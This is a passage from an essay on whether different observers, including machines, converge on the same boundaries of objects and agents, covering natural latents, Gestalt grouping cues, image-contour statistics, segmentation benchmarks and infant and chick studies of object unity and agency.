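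The pair announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Two outside researchers, Alfred and Jeremy, tried to improve its bound. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step. The online version of *Natural Latents* gained a note saying the problem was open again. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* recovered a partial result using a different measure of error, but left open whether that measure was the right one. A new proof followed on 11 August 2026.

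The translation theorem never depended on the faulty proof. The proof affects the search for natural latents in real data, where the stochastic kind is fairly easy to test for. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes the test, which is to look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If the new proof holds up, anyone who finds such a triple can expect to extract an ordinary natural latent from it.

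### Four pixels and two lamps

The most important assumption for the question of boundaries is that Alice and Bob agree in advance on how to split what they observe into parts. Wentworth and Lorell also mark this assumption as crucial.

Suppose that a camera with four pixels watches two lamps. The lamps switch on and off independently, and each is lit half the time. S is 1 when the first lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, and T does the same for the second lamp. The first lamp fills pixels p1 and p2, so p1 = p2 = S. The second fills the other two, so p3 = p4 = T. The natural latent depends on how the observer splits the pixels:

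- If the parts are {p1, p3} and {p2, p4}, each part shows both lamps. The natural latent is the pair (S, T), which has an entropy of 2 bits.
- If the parts are {p1, p2} and {p3, p4}, each part shows one lamp. The parts have nothing in common, so the only natural latent is a constant, with an entropy of 0 bits.
- If each pixel is its own part, there is no natural latent. A redundant variable would have to be a function of p1 and also of p3, which are independent, so it would have to be constant. But a constant does not explain why p1 always matches p2.

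If Alice splits the pixels in the first way and Bob in the second, they make identical predictions and both have natural latents, but nobody could compute her latent from his. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to agents who split the world in the same way. Bob's latent is empty, even though his split follows the boundaries between the lamps.

In many physical systems, the choice of split hardly matters. For example, almost any two distant chunks of a gas give the same temperature, and Wentworth expects this to be typical. But the boundary of the gas, unlike its temperature, is itself a way of splitting the world. Two observers who disagree about where an agent ends cannot use the theorem to settle the disagreement, because it requires them to already share a split.

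### Choosing the grouping

One reply is that an observer could use natural latents to choose the groups, putting pixels together only if they share a natural latent that is not constant. Pixels p1 and p2 share S, and p3 and p4 share T. A pair with one pixel from each lamp, such as p1 and p3, shares only a constant. Any group of three or four pixels includes pixels from both lamps, so it has no natural latent, for the same reason as before. The rule therefore groups the pixels by lamp, into {p1, p2} and {p3, p4}.

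Wentworth makes a similar suggestion about the world at large in his slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He says that, empirically, people can pick chunks of the world so that the information relevant far away fits into a low-dimensional summary. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a division of experience is natural when its parts neither duplicate each other nor add anything that was not there before. If we use entropy as a proxy for description length, the whole picture takes 2 bits. Describing the lamps separately also takes 2 bits, but describing {p1, p3} and {p2, p4} separately takes 4, because each lamp appears twice. This test favours the lamps over Alice's split, but not over treating all four pixels as a single object, which also takes 2 bits. The requirement of a shared latent is therefore still needed to choose between those two.

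The reply may look circular, since the groups determine the latents and the latents determine the groups. Soares raised this worry about defining a window by what one could deduce from other windows. Wentworth answers that standard clustering algorithms are circular in the same way. They start with provisional groups, compute the typical properties of each group, use those properties to reassign the members, and repeat. Usually only a few stable answers exist, and separate runs mostly agree. That seems right, but there can still be more than one stable answer, as when Beck and Ramstead's program found two ways to divide Newton's cradle.

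A harder problem is that the rule starts from pixels, and it can fail to find the lamps when the same picture is encoded differently. Suppose the camera stores the first pixel unchanged, then for each later pixel stores 1 if it differs from the one before and 0 if it doesn't. The first stored value is S. The second is always 0, the third is 1 when exactly one lamp is lit, and the fourth is always 0. The picture can be reconstructed from these four values, but the first and third are independent and the other two never change. No group of them shares a natural latent other than a constant, so the rule finds no objects.

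Chan, Lang and Jenner made this objection with two particles that are always on the same side of some point. The particles' positions share information, but physicists can describe the pair equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then no redundant information remains. Wentworth replied that the laws of physics act locally, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing up the world. In his view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant places, and an evolving animal's senses would not do so by default. One of the critics was tentatively sceptical of this reply, because many small local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to one that involves everything.

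The stored differences support the critic to some extent, since each involves only two neighbouring pixels. Wentworth could answer that recovering the last pixel requires every value before it, so the new description isn't really local. This is a good reason to expect agreement among animals, whose eyes all respond to light arriving from particular directions, but a weaker reason to expect agreement from a machine that learned about the world from compressed files.

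The rule also has trouble with objects that can be identified only from how their parts combine. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that a single atom isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, although a large chunk of the animal is. A precisely engineered nanomachine might have no small chunk that shows what the whole machine is doing. Wentworth called this an active topic of research. He would like to require only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to recognize the dog, but the simplest version of that idea fails because information can be spread artificially so that any 2% sample is enough to recover it and any smaller sample reveals nothing.

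### Chairs and flowers

The rule works fairly well on a rigid body. An observer who knows the shape of a wooden chair can work out roughly where every piece is from the position and orientation of one leg, and the small vibrations that remain are more or less independent. Position and orientation are therefore a natural latent over the chair's pieces at a given moment. The chair's shape is another natural latent, between moments. An observer can learn it from the chair on Monday or on Friday, and once she knows it, where the pieces were on Monday doesn't help her predict where they will be on Friday. (This ignores sound and heat, which also travel through the wood.) Wentworth suggests that these two latents are why it is useful to treat a chair as one thing.

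Any two pieces of the chair share its position, so half a chair would count as an object unless the rule requires the largest group that shares a position. But the largest group can include too much. On a moving train, the position of a seat reveals the positions of the woman sitting in it, the luggage and the carriage, so the largest group is the train. The woman counts as a separate object only if the observer also sees her get up.

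Her body is harder to recover than the chair because it bends, so the position of her left hand does not determine the position of her right. If the rule requires precision, it divides her into nearly rigid pieces such as the skull and the forearm. Allowing errors of a metre keeps her in one piece but also includes her coat and bag. An observer also cannot follow her through time by tracking her matter, since her body keeps replacing it.

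Wentworth takes up the same difficulty in *Pointing to a Flower*. He imagines a simulation of a garden that tracks every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program then has to keep track of that flower. The obvious methods all fail:

- The program could follow the molecules that were inside the boundary at the start, but the flower replaces most of them.
- It could watch the same region of space, but the flower may move.
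- It could look for something of the same appearance, but the flower may wilt, and other flowers may look just like it.
- It could follow a connected region of dense matter, but somebody may dunk the flower in a bucket of water.

His own proposal begins by extending the boundary through time, so that it encloses the flower at every moment. The program then measures how large a summary must be to hold all the information about the inside that is relevant far away. If the boundary follows the flower, the summary is relatively small. The flower's shape and colour affect passing insects and the eyes of onlookers, but noise in the surrounding air wipes out information about how its inner cells are arranged. If the boundary stays put while the flower moves, the flower starts inside and ends up far away. Its cells keep roughly the same arrangement, so the cells inside the boundary at the start reveal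 a great deal about something outside it, and the summary must include all that detail. The right boundary is therefore a local minimum, since moving it slightly in any direction makes the necessary summary larger.

This handles the replacement of matter well, because the arrangement persists while the molecules are replaced. It also fits the idea of choosing groups by what they share. The veins of a flower have much the same layout today as yesterday, so that layout is roughly a natural latent between the flower's earlier and later states. A woman's face, scars and brain wiring could play the same role for her body. Over a lifetime, however, the structure that persists might shrink to little more than her genome, and an identical twin has nearly the same one. So the program would have to follow her through a chain of overlapping resemblances instead of a single latent that lasts from birth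 to death.

Wentworth lists several problems himself. An observer who knew the position of every molecule in a deterministic world would have no uncertainty, so the program would have no shared information to measure. He suggests also counting what would happen if somebody interfered with the flower, which makes sense even in such a world. A boundary around every particle that ever touched the flower might leave even less information outside, so he adds a penalty for complicated boundaries. The penalty probably works, but its size depends on the language used to describe the boundaries.

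He had no working program, and proposed a wave as a simpler test, since a wave is made of different matter as it moves. Beck and Ramstead's burning fuse comes close to such a test, although their program uses a different criterion.

Readers of the essay proposed other boundaries that might also qualify. A petal has its own persistent structure, so its outline is probably a local minimum too. Wentworth agreed, and said that the user's initial drawing determines that the flower is selected. He also accepted another reader's example, the flower minus one particular cell, because a person who had been told about it could keep track of it. But he denied that every boundary qualifies. The northern half of a flower has no natural continuation if the flower rotates, and he thinks no culture has a word for it. He conceded that the choice among the remaining boundaries depends on which distant things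 an observer wants to predict.

Soares thinks that once the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be lots of natural abstractions, and which of them a mind attends to will depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. The flower's missing cell would make no difference to a rule that protected flowers. But a woman's boundary could be a local minimum with or without her phone, and whether it included the phone would matter to a rule that protected her.

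## Visual grouping cues and how far people agree on outlines

The theorems leave several sensible boundaries around the woman on the train, and only experiments can show whether people agree on one. Vision is a good place to start because the passengers opposite her all receive much the same light, and nothing in it marks where she ends. A handrail splits her coat into two patches, a shadow crosses her face, and her black shoes are almost the same shade as the floor. Brooks (2015), in *Traditional and new principles of perceptual grouping*, explains that a single object often reaches the eye as separate patches, with pieces of other objects in between. The visual system has to work out which patches go together.

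In the early twentieth century, psychologists of the Gestalt school, who studied how people perceive wholes, began to list the cues that guide this grouping. Max Wertheimer published the classic list in 1923. Five of the cues matter most here:

- **Proximity.** If eight dots in a row move closer together in pairs, people see four pairs instead of eight dots.
- **Similarity.** People group dots that share a colour, shape, size or orientation.
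- **Good continuation.** Where two curves cross, people see two smooth lines that pass through each other, not two bent lines that touch.
- **Closure.** Lines that enclose a space tend to form one shape. If somebody closes off the ends of the two crossing curves, people see a bow tie, so closure can override good continuation.
- **Common motion**, which Wertheimer called common fate. People group dots that move in the same direction, and also dots that converge on a point.

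Each cue works only if other things are equal. When spacing in a grid of dots favours rows but colour favours columns, people find the grouping ambiguous unless the dots in each row are very close together. Many people consider common motion a very strong cue, but Brooks knew of no experiment that had measured its strength against the other cues.

Psychologists have measured proximity more thoroughly than any other grouping cue. In a 1961 experiment that Brooks describes, Oyama showed people a four-by-four grid of dots for 120 seconds at a time, varying the spacing in one direction between trials. People held down one of two buttons to report whether they were seeing rows or columns. They favoured the direction in which the dots were closer, and the ratio of time spent seeing rows to time spent seeing columns was a power function of the ratio of the vertical gaps to the horizontal ones. If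 the power were 3, for example, people would see rows 50% of the time with equal spacing and 57% of the time with vertical gaps 10% larger. If the vertical gaps were already twice the horizontal ones, people would see rows 89% of the time, and increasing the vertical gaps by another 10% would add only two or three percentage points. Later experiments used lattices at many different angles and found that relative distance still predicted the grouping, although curved rows of dots grouped more strongly than straight ones with the same spacing.

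According to *Gestalt Perception* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a large majority of people report the groupings that the cues predict in simple displays like these. Whether a different kind of observer would report the same groupings depends on why the cues work.

### Do the cues predict what belongs together?

One hypothesis is that people use these cues because the cues predict which parts of an image come from the same physical object. Neighbouring patches often belong to the same object because objects hold together. The parts of a solid body also move together and are often made of the same material. If so, an observer that learned from the same world would have good reason to pick up the same cues, even if its brain were nothing like ours.

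The Gestalt psychologists had a different account, the law of Prägnanz, whose history *Prägnanz in visual perception* (Van Geert and Wagemans, 2023) reconstructs. The law holds that people organize what they see in a way that is as "good" as conditions allow, where goodness is close to simplicity and regularity. If only human brains had this preference, people could agree with one another and still disagree with a machine. However, the two accounts are hard to separate, because a preference for regularity would serve an observer well in a regular world. For example, Brooks notes that people may be sensitive to symmetry because it seldom arises by chance, or because the brain can represent symmetrical patterns efficiently.

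The first hypothesis is falsifiable, since it requires the cues to be informative in ordinary scenes. Brunswik and Kamiya (1953) addressed this question in *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*. A cue's ecological validity is how reliably it accompanies some fact in an observer's normal surroundings. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* credits Brunswik and Kamiya with first showing that the Gestalt principles have a basis in the statistics of natural images, and cites later studies that support this for proximity, continuity and similarity.

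One of those later measurements, reported in *Ecological statistics of Gestalt laws for the perceptual organization of contours* (Elder and Goldberg, 2002), compared the cues with each other. Elder and Goldberg asked people to trace the contours they saw in natural images, and a program turned each tracing into a sequence of short edges it had detected in the image. They then compared pairs of consecutive edges on a traced contour with random pairs of edges. The more a cue differs between the two sets of pairs, the more useful it is for grouping.

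A likelihood ratio expresses this usefulness as a number:

LR = p(cue | successive edges on a contour) / p(cue | random pair)

Suppose 30% of successive edges are 2 pixels apart, but only 3 in 100,000 random pairs are. The likelihood ratio for a gap of 2 pixels is then 0.3 / 0.00003, or 10,000. (These figures are invented, but the size is realistic. Elder (2018), in *Shape from Contour*, reproduces a map of likelihood ratios from the 2002 study, which takes account of both gap and alignment, and its scale runs from 1 to 1,000,000.)

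Even a likelihood ratio of 10,000 may not be enough to show that two edges belong to the same contour. If an image contains about 10,000 edges, the odds that a particular edge comes next on the contour start at about 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio brings them to about 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Other cues can raise the odds further. Elder and Goldberg found that proximity, good continuation and similarity of brightness are approximately uncorrelated, so an observer can multiply their ratios. If good alignment contributes a factor of 20 and matching brightness a factor of 2, the odds rise to 40 to 1, or about 98%.

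In another paper, *The Statistics of Natural Image Contours*, Elder and Goldberg found that proximity was by far the most powerful of three grouping cues, followed by good continuation and then similarity of brightness. Proximity in natural images followed a power law, which agreed closely with earlier experiments on how people group by distance. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because people appear to weigh distance roughly as the images justify.

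The power law is also scale-invariant, so the same rule holds for small gaps and large ones. If doubling a gap from 2 to 4 pixels divides the likelihood by eight, then so does doubling it from 10 to 20. An observer can use the rule from the next seat or from the far end of the carriage, which favours convergence. But because the rule works the same way at every size, it gives an observer no reason to stop grouping at a finger rather than a hand or a whole person.

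### From pairs of edges to whole outlines

Knowing which pairs of edges go together is not enough to produce an outline. According to Elder, Geisler and colleagues (2001) measured the likelihoods for all pairs of edges on an object, not just successive ones. One can assemble a contour from such pairs by assuming that if edge A goes with B, and B goes with C, then A goes with C. Elder objects that this generally produces an unordered set of edges instead of a line.

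Using only successive pairs avoids the problem. A program can score a contour by multiplying the likelihoods of its links, then search for the contour with the highest score. The search is fast because every piece of the best contour must itself be the best route between its ends. But Elder reports that these models generally do badly on natural scenes. One likely difficulty is that small errors accumulate. If each link were correct 98% of the time and the errors were independent, a contour of 200 links would be entirely correct less than 2% of the time.

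Gaps in an outline also make it harder to trace. The handrail in front of the woman hides part of the edge of her coat, so an observer has to decide which edge on one side of the rail continues which edge on the other. Geisler and Perry (2009), in *Contour Statistics in Natural Images*, took examples of this task from natural images. They measured how edges on real contours relate to each other, derived the best possible strategy for a Bayesian observer, and tested people on the same task.

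People are much better at finding outlines than the simple models are, so they must use more than successive pairs of edges. Elder suggests that the brain may combine local cues with global ones, and that a full account of how people see shape may require a model that can generate shapes as well as classify them. This complicates the argument that shared cues lead observers to converge, because two observers could give proximity the same weight and still draw different outlines if they had learned about different shapes.

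The measurements are also partly circular, because Elder and Goldberg used people's tracings to decide which edges belong to one contour. If people wrongly traced a line of separate pebbles as one edge because the pebbles were close together, proximity would look more reliable than it is. The tracers could see the whole image and recognize what was in it, so their judgments did not depend only on the three cues being tested. Still, the data show only that the cues predict what people take to be a contour. Showing that they predict physical unity would require a separate check, such as pulling on one part and seeing what moves with it.

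### Scoring agreement

The best-known comparison of people's outlines is *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, by Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues at Berkeley (2001). They collected people's divisions of a wide variety of natural scenes to serve as "ground truth" for testing computer programs, and found that different people's divisions of the same image were highly consistent. Some people divided an image more finely than others, however, and they designed their measure of error to take this into account.

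A small example shows what the measure leaves out. In an image of 100 pixels, one person outlines a woman who fills 40 pixels and leaves the other 60 as background. A second person outlines her head, which fills 10 pixels, separately from her body, which fills 30. The comparison calculates, for each pixel, the share of its piece in the first drawing that lies outside its piece in the second.

The first person's piece is the whole woman, who covers 40 pixels. For each of the 10 head pixels, 30 of those 40 lie outside the second person's head piece, so the error is 30/40 = 0.75. For each of the 30 body pixels, 10 of the 40 lie outside the body piece, so the error is 10/40 = 0.25. The background matches exactly, so its error is 0. The average over the image's 100 pixels is (10 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.15. In the opposite direction the error is 0, because the second person's head and body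 pieces both lie entirely inside the first person's outline of the woman.

A refinement-tolerant measure takes the smaller of the two averages, so it gives these drawings an error of 0. A measure without this tolerance takes the larger, 0.15. The table applies both measures to other drawings the second person might have made.

| Second person's drawing | Error with tolerance | Error without tolerance |
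|---|---|---|
| Head and body as separate pieces | 0 | 0.15 |
| Her 2-pixel phone as a separate piece from the rest of her | 0 | 0.04 |
| The whole image as one piece | 0 | 0.48 |
| The woman and 10 pixels of her seat as one piece | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The tolerance is justified because someone who outlines a woman's head and body separately doesn't deny that they belong to one woman, whereas someone who joins her to part of a seat has put the edge in a different place. Without the tolerance, the two drawings get almost the same error (0.15 and 0.17), although only the second contradicts an outline of the whole woman. The Berkeley result therefore supports a limited version of the convergence claim, since people could have cut across each other's outlines in many ways and apparently mostly didn't.

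But much of the reported agreement means only that people's outlines nest inside one another, whatever level of detail each person chose. A person who outlined nothing would agree perfectly with everybody. The phone is a more troublesome case. If one person includes it in the woman's outline and another draws it separately, the tolerant error is 0, but a protective rule would have to settle whether the phone counts as part of her.

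Hou, Yuille and Koch (2013), in *Boundary Detection Benchmarking*, ran a perceptual experiment on BSDS 300, the widely used benchmark from the Berkeley project. They concluded that many of its "weak" boundaries, those with little support, are unreliable. The refinement-tolerant measure would often miss this problem. If one person adds a dubious line that splits a wall in two and nobody else draws it, the line counts as a finer division of the same wall, so the error is still 0. Outlines can therefore score as highly consistent on that measure and still include many lines that most people would not draw.

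Hou and colleagues also found that the benchmark's scoring rewards programs for reproducing the doubtful boundaries. The score, F = 2PR / (P + R), combines precision (P), the share of a program's boundaries that match human ones, with recall (R), the share of human boundaries that the program finds. Suppose everyone draws the same 100 pixels of outline, one person adds 50 pixels that nobody else would, and the benchmark counts all 150 as correct. A program that finds only the shared outline has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, so it scores 0.8. It can raise its score to 1 by also reproducing the one person's extra lines. Hou and colleagues proposed treating the detection of strong boundaries as a separate problem, and reassessed nine leading algorithms. Strong boundaries are also better evidence about whether observers converge, since people agree on them when left to choose their own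 level of detail.

### Shadows and camouflage

Elder points out that many edges in an image come from shadows, shading and surface markings rather than the boundaries of objects. A striped scarf produces a dozen strong edges inside a single object, while the edge of a grey coat against a grey seat may be almost invisible. People can often tell object boundaries from other edges, partly because shadows tend to have blurred edges, but Elder says little is known about how the brain does it.

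Camouflage exploits the same weakness. If a moth's wings are the colour of bark, observers tend to group it with the tree by similarity. Bold markings that run to the edge of its wings can hide it even better, because they create strong edges in the wrong places and break up its outline. An observer who follows the cues will then divide the scene into patches that each combine part of the moth with part of the bark. When the moth moves, its parts move together while the bark stays still, so an observer can pick it out by common motion, a cue that infants also use.

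Camouflage is partly evidence for convergence. Birds that hunt by sight did much of the selecting that produced the moth's pattern, and the pattern also fools people, which would be surprising if birds and people grouped patches by unrelated rules. This suggests that two rather different brains rely on some of the same cues. It also suggests that they can make the same mistake, so their agreement on an outline would not show that it was the moth's.

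The case also shows that visual cues can miss a real boundary. Everyone who knows about the moth agrees that it ends at the edge of its wings, even when they can't see that edge, because they rely on what happens when somebody touches a wing or the moth flies off. The Berkeley outlines all come from still images, which don't contain that information.

### Surfaces and agents

To turn an outline into a boundary, an observer also has to decide which side of it is the object, and the cues give some help. Burge, Fowlkes and Banks measured a large collection of natural images that people had annotated and found that the object is more often on the convex side of a contour. Where a contour is horizontal, the object is more often below it, as with a hill against the sky. Motion also helps, because people tend to see one side of an edge as the object if the dots on that side move along with the edge.

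These cues indicate surfaces, and an agent's surface is only one of the boundaries someone might want to protect. Her outline on the train follows her coat where it covers her and her skin elsewhere. It doesn't show which parts of her take in information and which parts act, so it could not supply the passive and active boundaries in Critch's definition.

Attachment can also join an agent to things that are not part of it. Brooks describes how people see two circles as one group when a bar connects them, even if the bar is a different colour and the circles are closer to other circles. The effect appears in patients with Balint's syndrome, who can see only one object at a time. Shown two circles, such a patient will probably report one, but can see both if a bar joins them into a barbell. A woman gripping a handrail is similarly connected to it. People don't ordinarily see her and the rail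 as one thing, presumably because they know what women and handrails are, or have seen her let go.

Coordinated change can even lead people to group things that don't form a single object. In another experiment that Brooks reports, Sekuler and Bennett showed people a grid of squares that brightened and dimmed. One block of squares did so out of step with the rest, and people could tell from this whether the block was horizontal or vertical. Zarncke's program similarly merged solar panels that turned to face the same sun. Both the people and the program grouped things that changed together, but such things may share only a cause, not a body or a purpose.

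Outlines still carry some information about agents. Brain signals can differ between images with and without an animal as early as 150 milliseconds after the image appears. Elder and Velisavljević tested which cues people use to detect animals by removing brightness, colour, texture or shape from natural images. People relied on shape and texture rather than simple brightness or colour cues, and shape influenced their answers even when the image was on screen for as little as 10 milliseconds.

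An animal's outline is one of the first things people use to tell that it is there. That would give any observer with eyes a reason to find the outline, so observers are more likely to converge on an animal's body than on a household, which has no outline. But a stuffed fox has the same shape and fur as a live one, and neither would move in the still images these experiments used. An observer who had learned about foxes only from such images could outline both accurately and have no reason to treat them differently.

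## What infants and newly sighted people take to be one object or one agent

The people who outlined the Berkeley photographs had spent years learning what women, seats and hills look like, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same things. Infants have had far less time to learn, so if they divide a scene the way adults do, the division is either built in or can be learned from little experience.

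Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) that children start life with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She thinks these systems work automatically from birth, last for life and are shared with many other animals. A passenger on a train falls under three of them, since she is a solid body, pursues goals and shares experiences with other people.

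Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, list three principles that govern how infants think about objects:

- **Cohesion.** Objects move as connected, bounded wholes. If someone lifts a cup by its handle, the rest of the cup comes too.
- **Continuity.** Objects move on connected, unobstructed paths. A ball that rolls behind one screen cannot emerge from behind another without crossing the gap between them.
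- **Contact.** Objects do not affect each other at a distance.

Cohesion is nearly a rule for drawing boundaries, because it puts the edge of a thing wherever the shared motion stops.

### The hidden rod

Babies can't report what they see, so psychologists measure how long babies look at things. An infant who sees the same display repeatedly looks at it less and less, which is called habituation, and usually looks longer again when something new appears. Psychologists use the displays that infants treat as new to infer how they perceived the original one.

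*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) used this method with infants about four months old. A rod moved from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters took the block away and showed, in turn, a complete rod and two short rods with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had seen the partly hidden rod as one object should find the two short rods new, and an infant who had seen it as two pieces should find the complete rod new.

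The infants looked at the broken rod for 32.2 seconds longer than at the display in the last trial with the block, and at the complete rod for only 0.6 seconds longer. Another group had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved. They looked about equally at both test rods, so the first group's longer looking was not simply due to a liking for gaps. The table gives the average change in looking time for the moving rod and for five other displays that Kellman and Spelke tried, with 16 infants in each group.

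| What the infants watched first | Change for the connected object (seconds) | Change for the object with a gap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves, block still | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Rod and a mismatched red shape move together, block still | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Only the block moves | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Triangle and block both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |

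Infants perceived the visible parts as one object when the parts moved together, even if they differed in colour, texture and shape. When the parts did not move together, matching colours and aligned edges had no detectable effect. Ten undergraduates who rated the same displays did use colour and form, and they judged the stationary rod and triangle to be connected. The infants' responses did not contradict these judgments. In a further experiment, infants who had watched the stationary rod looked longer at two pieces with a very wide gap than at a complete rod, which suggests that they saw the rod continue behind the block but had no definite idea of how.

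Kellman and Spelke suggest that when the rod and block moved together, the infants may have seen them as one object because all the visible surfaces moved alike. Grouping by shared position likewise combines a seated passenger and her moving train into one object.

Common motion can also mislead infants about what is connected. For half the infants in the first experiment, the "rod" behind the block was two separate pieces that moved together. The infants could not have known this, and adults would have made the same mistake.

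Later experiments tested which kinds of motion matter. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant Perception of Object Unity from Translatory Motion in Depth and Vertical Translation*, found that infants saw a connected object when it moved up and down or towards them, just as they did when it moved from side to side. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) tested infants in a moving chair. The infants saw a connected rod when the rod moved, even if its image stayed in the same part of their visual field, but not when the rod stood still and only their own movement shifted its image, so they were responding to the rod's motion through the room.

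Infants follow the same rule when they use touch. Streri and Spelke (1989), in *Effects of Motion and Figural Goodness on Haptic Object Perception in Infancy*, gave infants a ring to hold in each hand, out of sight. Infants treated the rings as one object if the two moved rigidly together, and the regularity of the shape again made no difference. This is better evidence for convergence than another visual experiment, because touch and vision rely on quite different sensors.

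### Newborns

Infants can learn a lot in four months. *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects* (Slater, Johnson and colleagues, 1996) reports that newborns in two earlier studies looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces, which was the opposite of how four-month-olds responded. The newborns might not have noticed that the rod was behind the block, or the block might have hidden too much of it. So Slater and colleagues used a block a little over half as tall, placed it well in front of the rod, and added a dotted background that the rod covered and uncovered as it moved.

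It made no difference. Sixteen newborns, on average 42 hours old, spent 66% of their looking time on the complete rod, and 13 of the 16 preferred it. If newborns had no preference, 13 or more out of 16 would favour the complete rod about 1% of the time. Two-month-olds fall in between. They looked equally at both rods in one study that Slater and colleagues describe, but looked longer at the broken rod in another that used a smaller block.

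Infants may learn to fill in the hidden part during their first weeks, but Slater and colleagues also raised the possibility that the ability is innate and has to wait until newborns can detect the motion. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, tested this with stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears at one position after another instead of gliding between them. With this motion, newborns averaging 72 hours old saw a connected object. Spelke takes this as a sign that the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure beneath the cortex, is responsible for the ability. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, concluded from further experiments that the ability is "operative from birth, given the right conditions".

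Johnson, Davidow and colleagues (2008) argue in *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition* that learning plays a larger role. They measured how infants moved their eyes over the display and how well they distinguished directions of motion. The infants who perceived a complete rod scanned the display in a more targeted way, but their sensitivity to motion did not predict whether they did. On this view, infants come to see whole objects as they get better at looking in the right places. The evidence on both sides is compatible, since three-day-olds might perceive a complete rod under one special kind of motion and still have to learn to do so under ordinary conditions.

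An innate ability is probably weaker evidence for the convergence claim than a learned one. If every infant learns from experience that things that move together are connected, then separate observers have reached the same answer. But if infants inherit that answer, a thousand who agree provide little more evidence than one.

### Chicks and people who gained sight late

Experimenters can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it. In an experiment that Slater and colleagues describe, Regolin and Vallortigara imprinted newborn chicks on a partly hidden triangle. On the third day, the chicks consistently approached a complete triangle rather than a fragmented one. They completed the triangle within days of hatching, whereas the human babies Kellman and Spelke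 tested had already had months of visual experience.

Early experience still affects how chicks recognise objects. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood (2018) raised chicks in chambers where the only object in view was on a screen. Chicks whose object moved smoothly learned to recognise it from new angles, but those whose object changed abruptly between views were much worse at telling it from other objects. So a chick may be born ready to mentally complete a triangle, yet be unable to form a reliable idea of an object unless the object behaves as solid things normally do.

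Chicks and babies may not provide independent evidence, even though the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. Spelke argues that core knowledge is ancient and arose in ancestors common to many animals, and the superior colliculus has a counterpart in birds. If she is right, chicks and babies may agree because they inherited the same bias. Their agreement would still be some evidence about the world, because a habit of grouping things that move together would probably not have survived so long in such different animals if it usually gave the wrong answer. But it would be evidence that the habit works for vertebrates, which all need to find food and avoid collisions, and weaker evidence about observers with other needs. An octopus would be a more informative comparison, since its eyes and most of its brain evolved separately from those of vertebrates.

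People who gain sight late share infants' evolutionary ancestry but learn to see by a different route. *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues, 2009) describes three people in India who had been blind from birth until treatment. At first, good continuation and the junctions between lines helped them little. They tended to break pictures into too many pieces, treating each patch of one colour or brightness as an object. But when the parts of an object moved together, they could see them as one object, and seeing things move also helped them learn to recognise objects in still images. Their performance had improved after 10 to 18 months of sight.

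Infants seem to follow the same order. *The development of contour processing*, a review, suggests that early sensitivity to motion may support the later use of proximity and alignment. Four-month-olds, who can barely grasp, and newly sighted people, who have handled objects for years without seeing them, both begin by grouping what moves together. This is the best evidence in this area that different learning routes lead to the same boundaries.

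The evidence from newly sighted people has another weakness besides its sample of three. Long blindness may damage the perception of fine form more than that of motion. A patient known as M. M., who regained his sight after decades of blindness, perceived motion normally soon after surgery but had some trouble with form. Newly sighted people might therefore rely on motion because they perceive other cues poorly, and not because motion is the best guide to what is connected. Both explanations could be true, but showing this would require measuring how well each cue predicts physical connection.

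### Recognising an agent

Infants appear to use at least three cues to decide that something is an agent: it starts to move by itself, it responds to what others do, and it takes efficient routes to its goals. None of these cues requires a face or a human shape.

György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle, then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight to the large one, although they had already seen the jump. A second group, who had watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, showed no such preference, so a general interest in jumps doesn't easily explain the result. The infants seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest route available.

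In a study by Amanda Woodward (1998), infants as young as six months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the original toy, as if the toy mattered more to them than the path. The effect disappeared when a rod did the reaching. Judging by how long the infants looked at each toy, the rod also drew their attention to its target. This makes it less likely that the hand produced the effect simply by drawing attention to the toy it touched and so making that toy easier to remember.

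Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) found a similar result with five-month-olds and a plain box. The box moved by itself and kept approaching a cone instead of a cylinder, and infants looked longer when it later approached the cylinder. They did not look longer if only the cone had been present at first. An association between box and cone should have formed in both cases, so the infants' response seems to have depended on seeing the box approach the cone when the cylinder was also there.

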